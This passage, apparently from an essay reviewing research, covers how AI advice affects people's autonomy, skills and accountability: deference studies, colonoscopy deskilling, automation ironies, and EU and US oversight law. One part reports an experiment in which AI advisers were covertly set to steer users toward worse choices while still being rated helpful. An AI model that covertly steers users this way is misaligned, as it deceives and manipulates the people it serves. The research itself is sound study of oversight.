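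Payment helped a little in the fourth experiment, where the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question. Participants with AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and they said "I don't know" more often. The researchers had expected AI to weaken this last effect, but payment increased "I don't know" answers by a similar amount with or without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to use it.

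People still lost money, with or without AI. Under these rules, typing "I don't know" loses nothing, and answering makes money on average only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. In the fourth experiment, people without AI were right on 27% of questions and wrong on about 32%, so they lost roughly 3 cents on average over six questions. People with AI were right on 16% and wrong on about 76%, so they lost roughly 36 cents.

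This may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it wasn't because the advice was bad. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone who gets a definite answer from a librarian has good reason to stop saying "I don't know", even if the librarian happens to be wrong. Several stronger models often got all but the hardest question right, so trusting AI might have served participants well elsewhere. However, the payment results suggest that some people had doubts and acted on them only when errors cost them money. Nobody has yet tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right, or whether the risk of losing more than 10 cents would lead them to say it again.

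### Advice about one's own life

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the language model GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice.

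Whether that is a lot of deference depends on what the advice was. A man with a sore back may have been planning to walk more anyway. People may also tell researchers that they followed advice when they only half did. And a person who checked the advice against what she wanted can follow it and keep all three kinds of autonomy. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* also reports no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation, which is harder to reconcile with the view that chatbots help people live by their own values. But good career advice may take years to make a difference, and some good choices don't make people happier.

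Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in the conversations themselves, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude using a method designed to preserve users' privacy. They counted a conversation as potentially harmful if it risked giving someone a distorted picture of reality, leading her to value judgements that weren't authentically hers, or getting her to act against her values. All three can happen to someone who still has the final say. Suppose a woman asks whether her boyfriend's slow replies mean that he despises her. The chatbot might distort her beliefs by confidently saying yes after hearing only one side. It might distort her values by telling her that self-respecting people put independence first. It might distort her actions by writing a break-up message that she sends even though it doesn't reflect what she wants.

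Severe risks of this kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though *Who’s in Charge?* reports much higher rates for personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the research, breaks the figure down:

| What the conversation could distort | Rate of severe cases | Implied number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | about 1,150 |
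| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Anthropic says AI's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases, and these rates are consistent with that. They are rates per conversation, though, and one person may have hundreds of conversations. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 500 in a year would have about a 21% chance of at least one with a severe risk to her value judgements. But the risk is probably much lower for people who use the chatbot for code and higher for those who use it to talk about their marriages.

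The figures also measure only potential harm, since a conversation seldom shows what the user did afterwards. They probably miss the kind of influence the analysts experienced. If a chatbot makes an honest case for one of two reasonable options and the user chooses that option, the conversation may contain nothing that looks like distortion.

### Whether taking advice is itself a free choice

Many people would reply that taking good advice is an exercise of autonomy. A person who hires a lawyer still runs her own life. The woman with the suspected clot may want above all to survive, know that she can't judge the evidence, and conclude that the hospital's program is more likely to be right than she is. She has then reasoned for herself about what to trust, and the result serves her values. Working everything out alone might lead her to a choice that suited her less. Joseph Raz's account of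 authority supports her, because it allows someone to defer when that helps her act on her own reasons.

This defence works well for advice that a person has decided to take, but less well for the analysts who asked an agent for help with an analysis. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Some may have knowingly left the choice to the agent, but others may not have noticed that there was a choice to make, in which case they hadn't delegated anything. A person's deference counts as her own decision only if she knows roughly what she is handing over and can choose the adviser, see which options it tends to favour, and stop using it.

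Patients and employees often can't choose which AI advises them, because a hospital or an employer has already chosen. People who can choose could compare two diagnostic programs by how often each has been right, but no such record exists for advice about whether to leave a job. For that kind of advice, they have to choose an adviser by its priorities, as people do when they ask one friend and not another, so they need to know what those priorities are.

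An AI adviser's leanings are hard to see in a single conversation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday matters such as buying a fitness tracker or making up with a friend. Unlike the analysts' choices, each of these had one option that the researchers had designed to be best. Some advisers were secretly set up to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly 5 to 8 times. Yet 76% to 87% of participants called these advisers helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral adviser. The misled participants were slightly less satisfied, but a user who has used only one adviser has nothing to compare it with.

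An adviser can make its leaning easier to see by giving the best argument for each option or by asking for the user's view before offering its own, both of which Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest. Turner would give the agent standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might decide it differently. In a data analysis, an agent can check even more directly by running every combination of choices. Four choices with two options each make 16 analyses. If 15 of them favour a rollout, the agent's leaning hardly matters. If they split eight to eight, the board should hear that the data don't settle the question.

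People can also restrict an agent by telling it exactly what they want. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents studied the effect of an exposure, such as alcohol, on disease. The rate at which the model GLM-5.2 reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the task's framing fitted the model's expectations. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the measurements taken after the exposure. Precise instructions therefore gave the user more control, but more than half of the gap remained. Only someone who already understood the analysis could have written those instructions.

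Keeping control of work done with an AI takes time. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less. An employer that wants its staff to make up their own minds has to accept that they will sometimes get less done.

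An override button is not enough to let people withdraw from an AI's advice. In the fifth film experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, and "I don't know" responses almost disappeared, just as they had when people could choose to ask. A doctor whose screen shows a recommendation before she opens the file can reject it, but she can no longer find out what she would have thought without it. The hospital could let her record her own view first, though clinicians who do this may stick to wrong answers, as many did in the studies by Campagner and colleagues. People must also be able to reject the advice without being punished. An insurer's employees may formally have the final say, but they cannot use it freely if they risk discipline whenever they depart from a forecast.

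An AI adviser may gain too much influence over a person's values even if she chose it freely and can stop using it at any time. If she asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband and it answers without finding out what she wants from a marriage, its advice has to rely on some other idea of what a good marriage is. She may come to share that idea, and then the advice will seem to fit her values well.

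## Whether people keep the skill to spot wrong advice

A doctor may be free to reject a program's advice but unable to tell when she should. Suppose she read chest scans by herself for 20 years, then spent ten agreeing with a program that is nearly always right. Her hospital still relies on her to notice when the program misses a clot. She needs a skill for that which she now rarely uses, and which her younger colleagues may never have learned.

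### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think its human operators are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators are left with the rest, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than running the plant on a normal day, because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had less practice than before. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for years may be a beginner again, unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. They also know less about the current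 state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Watching the machine is no easier. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the machine was installed because it decides better than the operator. Even an attentive operator then has no good standard for judging its decisions.

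The first people to supervise a machine have usually done the job by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations wouldn't have their skills. A hospital that tests its doctors in its first year of using an AI program may find that they catch many of the program's mistakes, but this is weak evidence of how many would be caught by doctors who train with the program switched on.

Not all of this carries over to AI advice. A plant operator may have only seconds to act, but a doctor who doubts a recommendation can often look at the scan again or call a colleague. Bainbridge also argued mainly from general findings about memory and attention, so the paper doesn't show how quickly a doctor's judgement fades.

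### Three ways to miss the same error

Imagine that a program misses a clot on a scan and three doctors approve its report. The first could once have found the clot but has lost the ability, which is deskilling in the strict sense. The second trained with the program and never learned to find clots alone. Some researchers call this "never-skilling", as Germenis (2026) notes in *Ontological deskilling*, a philosophical article on medical expertise. The third could have found the clot but only glanced at the scan, because the program usually finds them.

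The hospital could tell the three doctors apart by switching the program off and asking each to read a set of old scans carefully. The third doctor should do well at once. The first should improve after some practice, and the second will need teaching. Many studies measure only whether people do worse without AI, so their results don't show which of these problems is the cause.

Germenis adds a different case, in which the doctor keeps her skill but it no longer fits the work. Precision medicine regroups patients by genetic markers or predicted response to treatment, so two people who once had the same diagnosis may now need different drugs. A doctor who is excellent at recognising the old disease could still miss a mistake in the new grouping, and practising without the program wouldn't help her catch it.

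### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

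The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But the later patients were also younger, and more of them were men. These differences don't seem large enough to explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so age alone could produce a six-point fall only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 29 percentage points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. Having more men should have raised detection.

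Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies that qualified for the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. Their total workload may not have grown that much, since the waiting-list patients partly replaced screening patients. A change in the mix of patients is harder to dismiss, because the researchers couldn't measure it. People from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the records give no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

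Some of the fall may also be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. But detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. A doctor who keeps searching that way without AI will miss growths that she can still recognise.

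Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages in the table aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

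| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. That would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill.

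A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies from rooms with and without AI at one hospital over three years. The hospital used AI throughout, yet detection in the rooms without it didn't decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. However, the study didn't randomize patients, and three more years of experience could have hidden some skill loss.

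The Norwegian result is also less firm than "no deskilling" suggests. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors' first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, and they might have improved more in that time if they had never used AI. The study had no group of trainees who never used it, so it cannot test this.

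The Polish figures also matter for the case for accuracy. If we compare only the later months, AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But the same doctors achieved 28.4% before they had AI, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials could exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it makes doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. However, the doctors may have missed mostly minor growths, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

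### Engineers who didn't learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half were allowed to ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that engineers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to catch an AI's mistakes. They also weren't significantly faster, because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

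Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more about Trio because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The trial can't measure loss of skill, though, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. To measure loss, researchers would have to test engineers on something they already knew, let some of them use AI for months, and then test everyone again without it.

How people used the assistant made a large difference:

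| Use of AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Handed over the task | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Handed over more and more of the task | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |

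The last group spent the most time and learned the least. However, each row averaged only about four people, and participants chose their own approach. Curious or able engineers may ask more questions and might have scored well anyway. It's a reasonable guess that asking for explanations helps, but the trial didn't assign anyone to do it.

### What ordinary work reveals

Longer-term evidence comes from an IT services company whose management discontinued software that automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied the effects in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*. The accountants had relied on the software for more than a decade, and Lenharo reports that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

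This is closer to true deskilling than the colonoscopy result, because the accountants once had the skill and paying attention didn't bring it back. But the evidence is a case study of one company, and the software wasn't AI. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later analysis by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, argues that neither workers nor managers may notice such a loss. The software keeps producing correct accounts, so nothing seems wrong until somebody removes it.

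In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began to use AI coding agents. Afterwards they reviewed code faster, in less detail and more permissively, but 228 developers on projects without agents changed in the same way, so the agents probably didn't cause this apparent complacency. Coding effort stayed stable, testing improved slightly, and descriptions of proposed changes became 76.8% longer.

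Awan therefore found no evidence that working with agents makes developers put in less effort. This doesn't show that they keep their skills, because an AI can write tests and long descriptions, so a developer who has forgotten how to find a subtle bug may still look busy and careful in the records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly says that workplace data in general show people using the skills they already have, but seldom show whether new workers are acquiring them. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is already eroding learning across the economy.

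### Players who improved

Go is the most encouraging example. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and players could later study with strong programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professionals' moves, as rated by a superhuman program, had improved after such programs appeared. Players also tried more new moves, which tended to be good. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, and a program's rating favours moves similar to those programs play, but it would still be hard to describe these players as deskilled.

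Professional Go players study with AI but have to play without it. If they copied its moves without understanding them, they would struggle as soon as an opponent played an unexpected move. Most doctors who use AI don't face this test, because they also have the program during their real work.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice site for contest programming that doesn't enforce any limits on AI. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. But among newer users who went on to reach the ICPC, an elite university contest, those whose records shifted further towards AI use did better when AI was banned.

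This doesn't prove that AI made the elite users better. People who let AI do their practice would probably have failed to qualify, so the contest would mostly have admitted those who had used it to learn. The comparison still suggests that people can use the same tool and end up with either result, and that testing them without AI helps show who used it to learn.

### Whether a lost skill matters

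Many people can no longer navigate without GPS and live well. If the program is always available and reads scans better than any doctor, the hospital may have no more reason to preserve its doctors' ability to read scans than their ability to do long division.

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) includes an example from the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening it. This is a good argument against trying to preserve every old skill, but patients who had complications before the technology caught up still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen.

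Outages alone may not justify keeping doctors in practice, though people often cite them as a reason. Suppose that the program makes mistakes in 10% of cases, a practised doctor in 20% and an unpractised one in 30%. If the program is down for 10 of 1,000 patients, unpractised doctors would make one more mistake than practised ones. Keeping doctors in practice by leaving them a random 5% of the patients would cause about five extra mistakes. On these figures, outages justify doing so only if the program is down more than 5% of the time.

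The answer changes if a single mistake can be catastrophic. A flight crew can't postpone a landing the way a hospital can often postpone a scan.

A program that gives bad advice is more dangerous than one that has stopped working. If the hospital bought a new scanner and the program's error rate on the new images rose from 10% to 30%, it would make 200 extra mistakes in the next 1,000 cases, and its reports would show no drop in confidence. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls can compensate for a fault and so hide it until it is out of control. Doctors who still read scans well might notice that they were disagreeing with the program more often.

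People might also fail to spot wrong advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) discusses a program that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked its scores against outcomes, they found that it scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use hadn't revealed the problem. Where outcomes show whether the advice was right, a few people who regularly compare the two may protect patients better than hundreds of doctors who are supposed to stay alert.

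That solution doesn't work for decisions with no ground truth, such as whether to detain a defendant or resign from a job. Someone has to be able to judge the advice on its merits, and people will probably lose that ability if nobody makes such decisions unaided. The case for preserving human skill is therefore strongest for these decisions, even though it is also hardest to measure whether people still have the skill to make them.

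### Ways to stay in practice

Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The main proposals are plausible, but researchers have hardly tested whether they preserve skill.

The most obvious remedy is regular work without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend scheduled periods with the AI disabled, in real work or in simulation. They think it is reasonable for doctors to shift effort to other tasks as AI takes over detection, as long as the hospital preserves the skills it will need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

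After the AI arrived, however, the Polish doctors still performed 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If their decline was real and AI caused it, alternating between aided and unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it, and working unaided on a random 5% of cases might do very little. The Japanese doctors, whose hospital also had rooms with and without AI, didn't decline. The evidence on this remedy is therefore mixed, and neither study was designed to test it.

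Practice on old scans with known outcomes would put no patients at risk, and a doctor could find out within seconds whether she was right. Bainbridge thought such feedback essential, because people build up working knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. An archive can also include rare conditions that she might not see for years, but not faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended preparing people for extreme situations by teaching them general strategies rather than specific responses.

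Another proposal is to have doctors record their own opinion before they see the program's. This gives them practice on every case and leaves a record of how well they do alone. Sánchez considers forming a view first to be part of good reliance on AI, but presents this as a conceptual framework, with no evidence yet that it improves patients' outcomes. Doctors may also stick to a first opinion that is wrong, as clinicians who answered first often did in the studies by Campagner and colleagues. A hospital could avoid some of this by asking for a first opinion only in a sample of cases, or by letting a second doctor settle disagreements.

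Planted errors are meant to keep people attentive. The hospital would occasionally show a doctor a wrong recommendation, see whether she caught it, and correct it before it affected a patient. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The closest evidence on AI advice comes from the study in which recruiters read applications more carefully when their AI was deliberately weakened. This suggests that visible mistakes keep people alert, but it doesn't show that planted errors preserve a skill over several years.

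Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Doctors who expect planted errors may also reject more of the program's good advice, so the hospital should count those rejections as well as the errors caught. It should also plant mistakes like those the program makes, because a doctor who catches an obvious error, such as a report that confuses the left lung with the right, might still miss a small clot.

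A few planted errors can't measure one doctor's skill precisely. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to report performance with and without AI separately, because a combined figure can hide a decline in unaided skill, especially if doctors use AI for most of their patients. But a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived, and another 820 from afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a decline as large as the one in Poland. A large department could collect that many, but a single doctor probably couldn't. A hospital that has already switched the AI on for everyone can no longer collect the first 820.

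## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose the hospital's program misses the woman's clot, a doctor approves its report, and the woman goes home and dies. Her family may want to know why the hospital sent her home. They may want money, because her children relied on her income. And they may want someone to take the blame, which could mean an apology, a dismissal or a criminal charge.

One person may not be able to meet all these demands. Perhaps only the developer can explain why the program missed the clot, and only the hospital's insurer can pay. Blame should go to someone who had a fair chance to act better, such as a manager who bought the program without testing it on the hospital's scanner.

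Sometimes nobody deserves blame. A patient may bleed badly after taking an anticoagulant she turns out not to have needed, even though her doctors were right to prescribe it given what they knew. She may still be owed an explanation and compensation.

### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system that failed. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

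In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of its core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading operators used instead misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a pipe that later became blocked and set off the accident.

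Rules can also direct blame to the human operator. American aviation law makes the pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Under its certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot then can't cope, only the pilot counts as having failed.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The software hadn't recognised her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features were off because Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

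The driver and the plant operators did make mistakes, so they may deserve some blame. Elish objects that other people with as much control, or more, escape blame. The examples are famous accidents, so they can't show how often this happens, and Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. Elish also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had traced the fault before the story became widely known.

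A doctor who can open the scan is easier to blame than a technician who has nothing to check. A hospital that adds a review step may increase the doctor's share of the blame without helping her find more errors.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't provide the oversight that the policies expect of them. Yet the policies make it easier to justify a faulty algorithm, because officials can say that a person has the final word. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2016, when it let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, police leaders blamed the detectives' work.

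Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This wouldn't rule out human oversight, since some people do it well, like the skilled minority of bail judges. But these requirements could make a good algorithm hard to adopt. An agency that leaves decisions to its staff doesn't have to prove that they decide well, so an algorithm could face a stricter test than the worse process it would replace.

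### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Some laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, which gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

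European data protection authorities don't accept token human involvement as a way around the word "solely" in Article 22. In their view, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If any human signature were enough, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every refusal that a program recommended.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted that argument, only the bank would have had to explain the score, and the bank didn't understand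 it.

A recommendation can therefore be a decision in law even though someone else formally makes the choice. The court didn't set a threshold for "strongly", and didn't need to, because the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. In less clear cases, knowing how often a person agrees with a program won't be enough to show how strongly they draw on it. If a program is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 80%, and their errors are independent, they will agree 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) even if she never looks at its answer. To measure how strongly she draws on the program, we need to know how often its answer changes her mind.

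Pressure on staff to follow an AI's forecast would also be good evidence that they didn't make the decisions themselves. An insurer would have trouble arguing otherwise in Europe if it disciplined employees for straying more than 1% from the forecast, as UnitedHealth's subsidiary reportedly did.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that handing over a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation of such a decision. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. One way to explain this is to say how different data would have changed the result.

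The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations no longer need one of the listed exceptions for most significant automated decisions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't be enough in the UK either.

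The British approach relies more on people complaining after a wrong decision. This is cheaper than restricting automation in advance, and may do little harm if most decisions are right. But few people may complain, just as few American patients reportedly appeal against UnitedHealth's denials.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves and sets the strictest duties for "high-risk" ones, including many used in credit, hiring, courts and medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other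 biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly answers Elish, because an overseer with no training and no power to stop the system could point to her employer's failure. It answers Green less well, because the Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify what share of a system's errors an overseer should catch, or how many correct answers she may change to wrong ones.

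These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products, 2 August 2028. On that timetable, a bank or hospital in the EU isn't yet required to provide the oversight that Article 14 describes, although it is already subject to Article 22 of the GDPR.

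### A single recommendation under American medical rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some programs that advise health professionals, but only if the professional can review the basis for a recommendation and is not meant to "rely primarily" on it, a phrase the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes from the statute.

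In 2022 the FDA considered a program a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. It softened this position in January 2026 in its revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the agency now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the law's other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still interprets the law as covering these programs as devices, and has only said that it doesn't plan to enforce the rules against them.

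A program that tells the doctor to treat a woman with a 25% chance of a clot probably wouldn't benefit from the exemption, because waiting for a scan is also defensible. If a scan had confirmed a large clot and she had no particular risk of bleeding, treatment might be the only appropriate option. A program that read the scan itself would still count as a medical device, since the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

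This is a reasonable place to draw the line, since a single recommendation conceals little when there is only one good option. But it is difficult to decide when that is so, and Covington and the National Law Review both note that the FDA hasn't explained how. A developer who considers only survival time could sincerely believe that just one cancer treatment is appropriate, while a patient who cares about side effects would consider two appropriate.

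JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the revision also drops an earlier discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions. Doctors are least likely to check a recommendation under those conditions. The National Law Review found that at least one passage, possibly left in by oversight, still excludes software for time-critical decisions.

The exemption makes the doctor the main safeguard, because the FDA leaves it to her to review each of the program's recommendations. If a patient sues, she may find it hard to defend herself by saying she trusted the program, even if her hospital gave her two minutes per case and no data on the program's errors.

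### How mock jurors judge doctors who override AI

Courts have decided few malpractice cases involving medical AI, so researchers ask people to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor gave her either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher. An AI had recommended either the dose she received or the other one. The treatment harmed her in every version. American adults rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

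Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and don't use lay juries in such cases. The table rearranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

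| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article gives the German doctors' third figure as 60.07, but its other statistics show that this is a misprint for 6.07.)

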